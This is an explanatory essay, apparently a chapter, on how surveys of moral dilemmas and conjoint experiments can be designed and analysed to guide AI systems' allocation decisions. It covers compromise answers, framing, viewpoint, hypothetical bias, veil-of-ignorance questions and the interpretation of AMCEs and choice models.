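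The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults on Mechanical Turk in 2016. Each person judged 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers, then judged the same 21 again after a change in who had supported or volunteered for the war. Fifteen versions offered at least one intermediate answer, and six offered only the two extremes.

Seventy-one percent of respondents chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians but not the maximum number. When a compromise was available, these respondents chose it 58% of the time. A forced choice would have recorded them as either refusing to kill any civilians or killing as many as it took to save every soldier.

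To check whether the compromises were careless, Guzmán and colleagues looked for contradictions in people's answers. If a person prefers outcome x to outcome y in one version, they shouldn't prefer y to x in another. They also counted contradictions across a chain of several choices. Someone answering at random would typically make 61 contradictions across the 21 versions. When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 59% of the people who compromised made none.

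A respondent who always picked the midpoint out of habit would also pass this test, because their answers would match a stable wish to save the same percentage of soldiers and civilians. But habit can't explain why respondents saved a larger percentage of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers, or why they spared more civilians when the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues summarised the average answers with a formula for how right an outcome feels. Slightly simplified, it is

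rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

where α is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the example above, the outcome with the highest rightness spares about 2.0 million civilians and saves 2.9 million soldiers at the first weight. At the second, it spares 2.9 million civilians and saves 1.6 million soldiers. An AI system could use such a formula directly, but it describes an average, and a public divided between the two extremes would also have a moderate average.

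Psychologists disagree about how people reach these compromises. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional alarm against harming people and deliberate calculation. Guzmán and colleagues argued that such an alarm would prevent people from compromising. Greene replied that the theory doesn't rule out compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) maintain that the theory still can't explain why the compromises are so consistent. Survey designers don't need to settle this disagreement, since both sides accept that people make such judgements.

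Survey designers should worry more about how often real choices resemble the ones in their surveys. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* argues that people are not given an explicit exchange rate between soldiers and civilians outside the study, so it is uncertain whether they would make the same trade-offs in real life.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, used dilemmas without exact numbers. They took 156 from film plots and adapted 151 from situations an AI system might face. Each dilemma began with two conflicting actions, and they added two more answers. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other "reframed" the problem, for example by bringing in someone left out of the original options.

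Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers normally took the most popular answer as the human choice. That choice was one of the added answers in 60.4% of dilemmas when people wrote the additions, and in 62.2% when the language model GPT-5 wrote them. Compromises made up 35% and 38% of the human choices, respectively, and reframed answers made up about 25% in both cases.

These figures are less striking than they look, because two of the four answers were additions and random picking would have chosen them half the time. Respondents chose the reframed answers no more often than chance, but they chose the compromises more often than chance and, on average, more often than either original action. However, the writers were told to make every added answer realistic, ethically defensible and likely to reduce the conflict, while the original actions had to oppose each other. Respondents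 may therefore have preferred the compromises partly because they were better designed.

The sample was also very small, with only 31 people, aged 19 to 34, split between this experiment and a companion one that offered just the two original actions. The four-option experiment alone collected 1,535 answers, so each participant's tastes had a large influence. With five judges choosing among four answers, two votes could put an answer ahead. Because nobody took part in both experiments, Choi and colleagues can't show that any individual switched from an original action to a compromise.

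A new option can also change how people compare the old ones. Choi and colleagues cite Ezio Di Nucci's 2013 work on the trolley problem, in which people were much less willing to divert the trolley once they could also sacrifice themselves. If researchers add a third answer and then discard everyone who chose it, the remaining answers may differ from those a two-option question would have produced.

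### The cost of an easy exit

An extra answer also lets people avoid a hard question. Designers often need guidance most on hard questions, and people tend to change their answers to them. A compromise can hide a preference too, because someone who chooses it doesn't reveal which value they would give up if they couldn't have both.

Excluding respondents who abstain or flip a coin can also distort the results. Suppose 100 people are asked to choose between a young patient and an old one, and 40 flip a coin because they think age shouldn't count. If 54 of the other 60 choose the young patient, a researcher who drops the coin flips will report 90% support for the young patient, although only 54 of the 100 people chose that patient.

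*Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), an experiment on how to display public transport fares, checks for a related problem. People facing large price differences might opt out more often in one version of the questionnaire, which would make that version's respondents look less concerned about price. The researchers modelled how the opt-out rate changed with the price difference and found no sign that it differed between versions (p = 0.451). Kidney researchers could similarly check whether coin flips become more common as the age gap grows, and whether they come mainly from people who object to using age.

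McElfresh and colleagues' respondents used the coin selectively. In the first study, they still chose a patient in 70% of their answers, and in the second, 26 of 132 never flipped the coin. Researchers could learn more from those who do flip it by then asking which patient they would choose if they had to. The first answer would show whether they think the difference between the patients should decide the matter, and the second would show any slight preference.

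Ordinary opinion polls rarely include such a follow-up, and their middle answers can hide a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys about AI. In a Pew poll from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

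The two polls asked different questions three months apart, so the gap between 9% and 34% doesn't measure the effect of the middle answer. But many of the 37% who gave the middle answer in Pew's poll may have leaned one way or the other. A reader who ignored them would conclude that 85% of Americans with a view were negative about AI. All five surveys found more negative views than positive, but the ratio was nearly six to one in Pew's poll and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

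## Wording, viewpoint and stakes

The Pew and Quinnipiac polls asked people different things. Moral surveys can also get different results from questions that describe exactly the same choice.

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under one and there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% of them chose the certain programme.

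Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shift to people avoiding risks when they think about gains and taking them when they think about losses. Most allocation dilemmas involve no gamble, so wording may not shift answers as much, but designers must still choose whether to describe an outcome as a gain or a loss. "Save the child" and "kill the pensioner" can describe the same manoeuvre by a car, and an answer that mentions only the rescue will probably attract more votes than one that mentions only the death. The dispute over "treat equally" was partly about this. Designers can state both consequences in every answer, or give each wording to half the respondents and publish both results.

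The verb in the question also matters, which is why Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney. People asked "What would you do?" have to predict their own behaviour, and an honest prediction may reflect fear, self-interest or reluctance to be the one who acts.

### The passenger, the pedestrian and the clock

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested two further influences in seven studies, using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first study, a self-driving car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian on a crossing. American respondents imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose what the car should be programmed to do.

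Most people in every group spared the pedestrian. Among those who imagined being the passenger, 32% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those who imagined being the pedestrian and 31% of observers. The time limit made a larger difference, with 37% choosing to kill the pedestrian under the long limit and 22% under the short one.

The gap widened when there were two passengers and one pedestrian. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4% of those in a hurry chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 60% of those with more time. In another study, where the second passenger was a child, the figures were 12% and 57%.

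These online results probably exaggerate the effect of time. The software let people overrun the limit, so the researchers dropped anyone in the hurried group who took more than about seven seconds and anyone in the other group who took less. In the first study, this removed a quarter of the participants. It also undid much of the benefit of random assignment, because one group now contained only fast responders and the other only slow ones, and people who answer quickly by habit may hold different views.

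The seventh study avoided this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people judged 28 dilemmas from each of the three viewpoints. The computer enforced the limit and repeated any dilemma a participant had missed. No participants were excluded. The numbers of passengers and pedestrians varied from one to four. The table shows how often participants chose to kill the pedestrians.

| Imagined viewpoint | Five-second limit | 60-second limit |
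|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

Viewpoint mattered more than time here. Changing from pedestrian to passenger moved the result by 15 to 23 points, while the extra time moved it by 3 to 11. Every participant took all three viewpoints, so differences between people can't explain the effect of viewpoint. However, participants could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The evidence on time is weaker than it looks because the 10,752 decisions came from only 128 people, about half under each limit, and Frank and colleagues mention no adjustment for this.

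They explain the effect of time with dual-process theory. On this account, hurried people fall back on a simple rule, such as never harming a pedestrian, and people with more time count lives. But five seconds is also very little time to count the figures in two pictures, and a respondent who overlooked the second passenger was in effect answering the one-against-one question. Either way, an AI developer has little reason to prefer hurried answers, because the people who decide the car's policy have months to do so, even if the car has only a fraction of a second to act.

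Viewpoint is harder to deal with because leaving it out doesn't make people neutral. Across the six online studies, observers answered much like passengers and differed from pedestrians. Frank and colleagues suspect this is because most of their respondents often travelled by car. If so, respondents from a car-owning public will tend to favour the people inside the car, even when they aren't asked to imagine being passengers.

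### Not knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a different way to achieve impartiality. He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Unlike an onlooker, a person behind the veil has a stake in every position. Survey researchers have adapted this idea by asking respondents what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected.

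In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, pushing one person off a bridge saves five others. A respondent who is equally likely to be any of the six has a one-in-six chance of dying if the person is pushed, and a five-in-six chance otherwise. A self-interested respondent behind this veil of ignorance would therefore favour the push, which most people reject when asked directly.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on the format with 6,261 people. Participants who answered a veil question about a dilemma before judging the ordinary version were more likely than others to choose the greater good. This held in the footbridge case, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities. Huang and colleagues found that anchoring on the first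 answer, practice with probabilities and simply imagining other people's perspectives did not account for the difference. The method deliberately uses the influence of one question on the next, which other researchers try to remove.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. They took part in a group tree-harvesting task with real money at stake, in which some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either maximise the group's total harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or help the worst-off players. Participants who did not yet know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their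 position, even when changing it would have paid them more.

So the veil led people towards the greatest total benefit in one set of experiments and away from it in the other. Differences between the options explain much of this. On the footbridge, everyone could lose the same thing and somebody dies whatever happens, so a wish to protect the worst-off person gives no reason to prefer either action. In the harvesting game, that wish conflicts with achieving a larger total. In such conflicts, Harsanyi thought that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst position. A veil question reduces self-interest but does not settle that disagreement.

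A veil-of-ignorance question may also replace a moral question with a gamble. Suppose a kidney would give a 30-year-old 40 more years and a 70-year-old ten. Behind the veil, respondents are equally likely to be either patient, so they have a 50% chance of receiving the kidney under either policy. But favouring the younger patient gives them an average of 20 extra years, while favouring the older one gives them only five. A prudent respondent will choose the younger patient, even if they believe that age shouldn't count. Designers who use this format should therefore also ask a separate group the same question without the veil and compare the answers.

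### Pictures, animations and virtual reality

A picture can convey information that researchers did not intend. In one of Frank and colleagues' studies, the passenger sat in either the front or the back of a self-driving car with no visible steering wheel. Among people who imagined being the passenger, 18% chose to kill the pedestrian when the passenger was in front and 45% when the passenger was in the back. The researchers think people held someone in the usual driver's seat partly responsible, even though that person had no control over the car.

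Another study showed respondents a drawing of a pedestrian crossing at a red light. The researchers expected less sympathy for this pedestrian, but respondents were more protective than usual. The researchers then noticed that respondents could have taken the red light as a signal to the car. In the laboratory study, which had clearer lights, the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrian crossed on red. The samples and designs also differed, but the ambiguous drawing seems to have reversed the result.

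*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared black-and-white schematic drawings with 3D animations of the same traffic scenes, both with a written description. The 204 participants, mostly students, rated considerations such as physical harm, damage to the car and the pedestrian's own responsibility, rather than choosing whom to save. The scale ran from 1 to 5 and measured how relevant each consideration was to what the car should do.

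In scenes with little danger, the average rating for protecting the car fell from 3.8 with drawings to 3.1 with animations, while the rating for physical harm rose from 3.6 to 3.8. In dangerous scenes, the rating for the pedestrian's responsibility rose from 3.1 to 3.6. Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, but the ratings don't establish this, because nobody had to give up one consideration for another and the ratings for social status rose too.

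The animations may instead have changed what people believed was happening. Participants recognised the low-risk scenes as low-risk 60% of the time with drawings and 50% with animations. If a scene looks more dangerous to people, it makes sense for them to care more about injuries and less about the paintwork, whatever their values. The two groups also took part about a year apart, so there may be other differences between them. Asking respondents how likely they think an injury is would help separate a change in beliefs from a change in values.

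Francis and colleagues (2016) found in *Virtual Morality* that people may be more willing to sacrifice one person for several in virtual reality than in a written scenario. But a headset usually places people inside the scene, so it changes their viewpoint as well as the medium. Gros and colleagues used animation instead because they wanted participants to judge as members of society, not as drivers or pedestrians.

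### When an AI makes the decision

Surveys meant for AI systems sometimes borrow findings about human decision-makers. Whether this is safe depends partly on which judgement the researchers ask for.

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 undergraduates a trolley case in which either a railway worker or an AI program controlled the switch. The students learned what the worker or program had done and rated the behaviour on 100-point scales. They gave the AI more blame (44 against 32) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53 against 62), whether or not it had diverted the trolley. Ratings of how permissible and how wrong the behaviour was did not differ clearly between the AI and the worker. Only the difference in blame would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four ratings at once.

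A second experiment gave 194 students the footbridge case. Pushing someone scored 38 for morality and refraining scored 64, and none of the reported ratings differed clearly between human and AI agents. A third experiment, which included both cases, produced the same pattern.

Earlier studies disagree with these results and with each other. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bertram Malle and others in which people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person for four, and blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. A group led by Takanori Komatsu found no difference in how wrong people judged the actions of humans and robots. It is safest to name the AI in the question. The designer should also ask what the AI may or should do, because people can blame an AI more for a decision without wanting it to decide differently.

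The setting can also change such results. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) tested an earlier finding about how the decision-maker's role affects moral judgements of a trolley case. When they used a more familiar situation, the effect reversed. A difference in how people judge humans and AI systems at a railway switch is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge them in a hospital.

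### One case or a rule for every case

An AI system applies its policy to everyone, which seems a good reason to ask people about general rules rather than individual patients. Sullivan (2020), in *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, asked the same 311 Americans both kinds of question.

For the individual cases, Sullivan described two patients by how long each would live with and without a transplant. In one question, Patient A would live six months without it and 24 with it. Patient B would live nine months without it, and B's survival with it rose row by row from 24 months to 48. Respondents marked the row at which they would switch from A to B, which showed what they cared about:

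- Someone who wants the organ to be used for as long as possible switches once B would live more than 24 months.
- Someone who wants the largest gain in survival switches once B would live more than 27 months, because A gains 18 months and B then gains more than that.
- Someone who always helps the patient who would die first never switches.

Respondents also ranked these three rules, along with a random draw and no transplant. Forty percent ranked the largest gain in survival first, and 36% ranked the longest use of the organ first. But only 5.5% made the choices that the survival-gain rule requires in all four individual questions, and 18% made those that the longest-use rule requires. Only 27% followed any one of the rules in all four questions.

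This test is strict, since someone who cares mostly about total survival but a little about equality might switch at 32 months and match no rule. Its strictness also makes the result useful, because it picks out people who combine aims that simple rules keep separate. Many people seem to do this, and a system that followed their favourite rule would often contradict their own judgments.

The verdicts aren't automatically more trustworthy. A respondent who likes the idea of using an organ for as long as possible may not have noticed that this rule would choose a patient who would live 21 months with the transplant and 20 without it over a patient who would live 20 months with it and only one without it. Here too, letting people revise their answers after seeing such cases would help.

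### Imagined and real stakes

*Hypothetical bias* is economists' term for the gap between what people choose in imagined cases and what they choose when the choice has consequences. Sullivan used cats to measure it because researchers can't hand out human kidneys for a study.

Kidney transplants for cats cost between $12,000 and $18,000, and many owners can't afford them. Sullivan's respondents first answered hypothetical questions about human and cat patients. They then signed a second consent form saying that their next answers might decide a real case, and answered the same questions again. One respondent, drawn at random, would determine which of two sick cats received $12,000 towards a transplant. The other cat was unlikely to get a transplant.

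When the stakes became real, 46% of people ranked the rules differently, including 25% who changed their first choice. In the individual cases, 83% gave at least one different answer.

To compare the overall pattern, Sullivan assumed that people value a pair of survival times, x and y, according to the formula

value = (x^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and estimated ρ (rho) for each person. A person with a ρ of 1 cares only about total survival and would switch at 27 months in the example above. As ρ approaches zero, the switch moves to 36 months, and the lower ρ falls, the more weight the shorter-lived patient gets. About a quarter of respondents moved from one side of zero to the other between the imaginary and real questions. But they moved in both directions, and the average hardly changed, from −0.32 to −0.29 (p = 0.50).

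Sullivan concludes that answers to imaginary questions are reliable for a population but noisy for an individual. The finding about populations is encouraging for anyone who wants a single policy for everyone. The finding about individuals is less secure, because the imaginary questions always came first and no group answered them twice. People often change their answers when a question is repeated, so the experiment can't show how many of the changes were due to the real stakes.

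Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, found a difference in the average as well. They brought 192 Belgian students, one at a time, into a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One held five mice and the other held one. After 20 seconds, the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered shocks, but only 12 students later said they had been certain of this. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button. In the real version, 16% left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34% in the imagined one.

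All the students had also rated ten written trolley-type dilemmas. These ratings predicted the imagined choice about the mice but did not predict the real one to a statistically significant degree. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that written dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

Critics pointed out that one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two differ, and a direct test found no difference. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study was too small to settle this. The groups also differed in timing, since students in the imagined version answered straight after the ten dilemmas, while the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment on real choices, answers to written dilemmas did predict behaviour moderately well.

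Even strong evidence that people act differently from how they say they would does not show that surveys mislead AI designers. The students in the imagined version were asked "Would you press the button?", so the experiment tested how well people predict their own actions. A survey about an AI's policy asks people what ought to happen, and their real behaviour is not always a better guide to that. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imagined one, but few of them would want an AI to copy what they did instead of what they said.

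Sullivan's experiment is closer to the AI case because respondents stated their priorities in advance. Someone else would later apply those priorities to patients the respondents had never seen, much as a developer would apply survey results. The remaining differences are that the patients were cats and that each respondent had only a one-in-311 chance of deciding anything.

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, each participant faced the real dilemma twice, and about a third changed their choice the second time, mainly to spread the harm fairly between the possible victims. A survey that treats every dilemma as a separate event can't detect this preference, which matters for policies because an AI system will face similar cases repeatedly.

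When researchers can't create real stakes, they sometimes try to get people to answer as if the stakes were real. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tested a "cheap talk" script, which explains hypothetical bias and urges respondents to treat the choices as real. They asked 651 Dutch adults to choose between organ transplant policies that would save more lives but raise everyone's health insurance premiums. Without the script, respondents would pay €3.72 a month to prevent 100 deaths. The script reduced this amount by €0.93, or by €1.33 when a follow-up question made people think about it. The amount they would pay for a better quality of life after a transplant did not change significantly.

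The script gave people a reason to think about their own money, which most allocation dilemmas don't involve, so it might have little effect on the kidney question. Smeele and colleagues also can't show that the lower figures are more accurate, because nobody actually paid. A script that warns people against overstating what they would pay may simply be another wording that lowers their answers.

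## Turning choices into weights for each feature

After a survey closes, researchers have a list of pairs and a choice for each. They can compare how often respondents chose profiles with each level of a feature, which gives the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Or they can fit a model of how people choose, which gives each feature a weight and predicts the choice in any pair. Neither the AMCE nor the weights measure what most people want, although both are easily mistaken for that.

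### Counting choices

Hainmueller and colleagues define the AMCE through a comparison that nobody can make directly. Take a kidney patient and a rival for the same kidney. Let Y be 1 if a respondent would choose the patient and 0 if not. Now change the patient's age from 70 to 30, leave everything else alone, and see how Y changes:

AMCE = average of [Y(aged 30) − Y(aged 70)]

Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, points out that this formula averages over respondents, the patient's other features, and the rival's features. Most arguments about the AMCE are about one of these three averages.

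No respondent sees the same pair at both ages, but if the levels are random, a subtraction is enough:

estimated AMCE = share of 30-year-olds that respondents chose − share of 70-year-olds that respondents chose

Suppose a survey contains 1,000 pairs, with 1,000 patients of each age. If respondents choose 560 of the younger patients and 440 of the older ones, the AMCE of being 30 is 12 percentage points. As with the effect of children in the ventilator survey, the gap is about twice as large in the pairs where the patients differ in age. In those pairs, respondents choose the younger patient about 62% of the time and the older one about 38%.

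The subtraction rests on three assumptions:

- The levels are random.
- Earlier pairs don't affect the answer to the current one (no carry-over).
- It makes no difference which patient appears on which side (no profile-order effect).

Researchers can guarantee the first by design. They can test the other two, but shuffling averages such effects rather than removing them (see the section on order).

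Researchers can still rule out absurd combinations, but they then have to compare features more carefully. In a survey about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues described immigrants as doctors or research scientists only if they had at least two years of college. Comparing doctors with all other workers would therefore partly measure the effect of education. So they compared occupations separately within each level of education that allowed both occupations, then averaged the results. They also widened the margins of error because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

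This method needs no theory of how people decide, and it needs little data on each profile. In Hainmueller and colleagues' survey on presidential candidates, 311 people judged 1,733 pairs drawn from 186,624 possible candidate profiles. Hardly any profile can have appeared twice, but each level of each feature appeared hundreds of times.

### Fitting a model of choice

An AMCE doesn't say which of two particular patients should get the kidney. For that, researchers usually turn to a random utility model, in which each patient's utility, u, is a weighted sum of features. In the most common version, the *logit model*, the chance that a respondent chooses A over B is

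P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Only the difference in utility counts, so any feature on which the patients are equal drops out.

In the example from the start, patient A is 35, has four drinks a day and has two children, while patient B is 60, has one drink a day and has no dependants. Suppose a survey gives weights of −0.04 for each year of age, −0.3 for each daily drink and +0.5 for each dependant (these numbers are invented). Compared with B, being 25 years younger adds 1.0 to A's score, the three extra drinks subtract 0.9, and the two children add 1.0. A's score is therefore 1.1 higher, which the formula converts to a 75% chance that a respondent chooses A.

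The weights also give exchange rates between features. A dependant offsets 0.5 ÷ 0.04 = 12.5 years of age, and a daily drink counts against someone as much as 7.5 years of age. These ratios are more reliable than the weights themselves, because the model fits smaller weights for every feature when people answer more randomly.

The *Bradley–Terry model* is the same idea in another form. It gives each profile a positive score, s, and the chance of choosing A is

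P(A) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If each score equals e^u, this is the logit formula, and the 75% above corresponds to odds of three to one. Freedman and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model for their kidney survey. With only eight profiles, researchers can give each one its own score without assuming that the effects of age and drinking are additive. With 690 profiles, as in McElfresh and colleagues' survey, they have to build the scores from features. Both approaches assume a single scale, so if respondents prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by nine to one. Researchers can check this against the responses.

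Hainmueller and colleagues object that a model of this kind is valid only if people choose the way it assumes. The objection is fair, but a designer needs some model to decide between a pair that nobody has judged. It seems sensible to estimate the weights both with and without such a model, and to be suspicious if the results disagree.

### An average that contradicts the majority

Suppose a survey varies only age (young or old) and dependants (some or none), evenly and independently. Sixty per cent of respondents decide by dependants and favour the young only to break ties. The other 40% always favour the old. Respondents settle any remaining ties by coin toss.

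In the first group, take a young patient and a random rival. Half the time the two differ in dependants. The young patient is then as likely as not to be the one who has them, and so wins half of these contests. The other half of the time they are tied on dependants. If the rival is old, the young patient wins, and if the rival is young, a coin decides, so the young patient wins three quarters of these contests. Altogether, the chance is

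½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 62.5%

An old patient does equally well when dependants differ, but wins only a quarter of the ties:

½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 37.5%

The AMCE of being young in this group is therefore +0.25.

In the second group, respondents always choose an old patient over a young one, and they choose each patient half the time when both are the same age. Young patients are therefore chosen 25% of the time and old patients 75%, so the AMCE of being young rather than old is −0.50.

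| Respondents | Choose a young patient | Choose an old patient | AMCE of being young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependants first, then youth (60%) | 62.5% | 37.5% | +0.25 |
| Always the old (40%) | 25% | 75% | −0.50 |
| Everyone | 47.5% | 52.5% | −0.05 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.50 = −0.05. The survey seems to show a slight preference for the old, although 60% of people would choose the young patient if the two were otherwise alike. The minority outweighs the majority because it considers age in every case, while the majority considers it only to break ties.

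A utility model has the same problem. A logit model fitted to everyone's choices in this example gives youth a weight of about −0.25 and dependants about +1.4. A system built on either set of numbers would choose the patient with dependants and, if the patients were tied on that, the older one. It would therefore go against the majority in every pair where the patients differ only in age, which is a quarter of all pairs.

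Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) made this point about elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Political scientists often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most voters prefer the feature. The paper shows that the AMCE can be positive when most voters prefer the opposite, even if every voter is perfectly rational. Imai reproduces its example, which has five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each party. Three voters rank both Republicans above both Democrats and prefer the man within each party. The other two rank both women above both men. Men win three of the four contests between a man and a woman, each by three votes to two. But the Republican woman beats the Democratic man by five votes to none, which is a large enough margin to make the AMCE of being male negative, at −1/15.

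Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied with Kirk Bansak in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023). They accept the mathematics but think the right measure is an average that reflects how strongly people feel. Most voters are right-handed, and perhaps most would prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal. Counting how many voters prefer each option would then make handedness look like one of the most important features in politics. The AMCE would be close to zero, because handedness matters very little when candidates also differ in party and policy. They add that in elections the AMCE is simply the average change in a candidate's share of the vote. Of the 82 articles on voting they reviewed, 87% studied vote shares or the individual votes behind them.

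Imai concludes that the two sides agree on what the AMCE is and disagree only about which quantity is useful, which depends on the application. For AI systems, I expect the useful quantity to depend on how the system uses the feature, and the vote-share argument applies only in part.

Kidney patients are not chosen by election, and a high vote share doesn't help a patient who loses. If a system weighs age against other features in every decision, the strength of people's preferences matters, and the AMCE reflects it. If a system uses age only to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues' algorithm did with its weights, the designer needs to know which patient people prefer when the patients differ only in age.

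Researchers cannot answer that second question well with ordinary conjoint data. Bansak and colleagues calculate that with eight two-level features there are 16,383 distinct contests between, say, a woman and a man. A thousand respondents answering 20 questions each would supply little more than one answer per contest, so researchers must fill the gaps with a model. Bansak and colleagues consider the share of people who prefer a given level practically impossible to estimate from a survey of the usual size. A simpler solution is to add some pairs that differ in only one feature, like those in Wilkinson and colleagues' ventilator survey, and report those results separately.

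### The mix of cases

The AMCE also depends on which patients the survey happens to show. In the worked example, half the patients had dependants. Suppose that only 10% do, and that everyone keeps the same opinions. Two random patients are now tied on dependants 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) instead of 50%. Across all respondents, being young raises a patient's chance by 10 points when the two are tied on dependants and lowers it by 20 points when they aren't. The AMCE becomes

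0.82 × 0.10 − 0.18 × 0.20 = +0.046

The slight preference for the old has become a slight preference for the young.

This is the subject of an article by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*. They compare the AMCE from an even mix of profiles with the AMCE from a realistic mix. In simplified form, the gap between them is

sum over all cases of (effect of the feature in that case) × (real share of that case − its share in the survey)

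The gap is large only if the effect varies from case to case and the survey's mix of cases is far from the real one. If age had the same effect in every case and for every respondent, neither the mix nor the dispute about majorities would matter.

The main example used by de la Cuesta and colleagues is a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 features. Being a woman made almost no difference to candidates for Congress (−0.09 points). But the computer had drawn every level of each feature with equal probability, so two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with three of the 296 Republicans actually in Congress. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the profiles to resemble sitting members, they found that women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage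 as Democrats, both of which the even mix had hidden. The reweighting changed little in the presidential contests, where the effect of gender depended little on the other features.

Even mixes are still the norm. De la Cuesta and colleagues found them in 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed from political science journals, and fewer than 4% of the studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice of mix. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended an even mix as the default, while warning that researchers could exaggerate an effect by choosing a convenient mix. But Imai advises that nobody should use an even mix without justifying it.

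Researchers can draw profiles in realistic proportions from the start or reweight the answers afterwards, though reweighting is less precise. Awad and colleagues had to reweight because the Moral Machine showed scenes without crossing signals more often than scenes with them. They weighted each answer in inverse proportion to how often its type of scene appeared. Reweighting can't help with combinations that the survey never showed.

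For a kidney system, the obvious target for the survey's mix of patients is the waiting list, unless the system only chooses between patients whom the medical rules have left tied, since those patients may be unusual. A realistic mix also contains few of the rare cases that cause the most trouble, so a designer may want to oversample them and correct for it later. An AMCE is hard to use in other settings without a description of the mix it was estimated from.

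### Correcting for careless answers

Some answers don't match what the respondent thinks. The earlier section on order showed that people who always click on the left pull every result towards 50%. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, treat the problem more generally. They assume that each respondent has a true preference in every pair and reports the opposite with probability τ (tau). If p is the true share who prefer A, the survey will record

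p × (1 − τ) + (1 − p) × τ = p × (1 − 2τ) + τ

An AMCE is a difference between two such shares, so the τ at the end cancels, and the measured AMCE is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2τ. To undo the damage, researchers divide by the same number:

corrected AMCE = measured AMCE ÷ (1 − 2τ)

Researchers can estimate τ, the chance that an answer is wrong, by repeating a question. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). At 75% agreement, close to what Clayton and colleagues found, τ is about 0.15, and a measured effect of 10 points becomes 14 after correction. For surveys without a repeated question, Clayton and colleagues measure how often a person's answers agree when two questions differ in seven features, then six, then five, and extend the line to zero differences. In the eight studies they tried, the result was close to the direct estimate.

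Clayton and colleagues found that errors are about equally common across pairs, so the correction doesn't change the ranking of features or the ratios between their AMCEs. A designer who only wants to know whether dependants count for more than drinking can ignore the correction.

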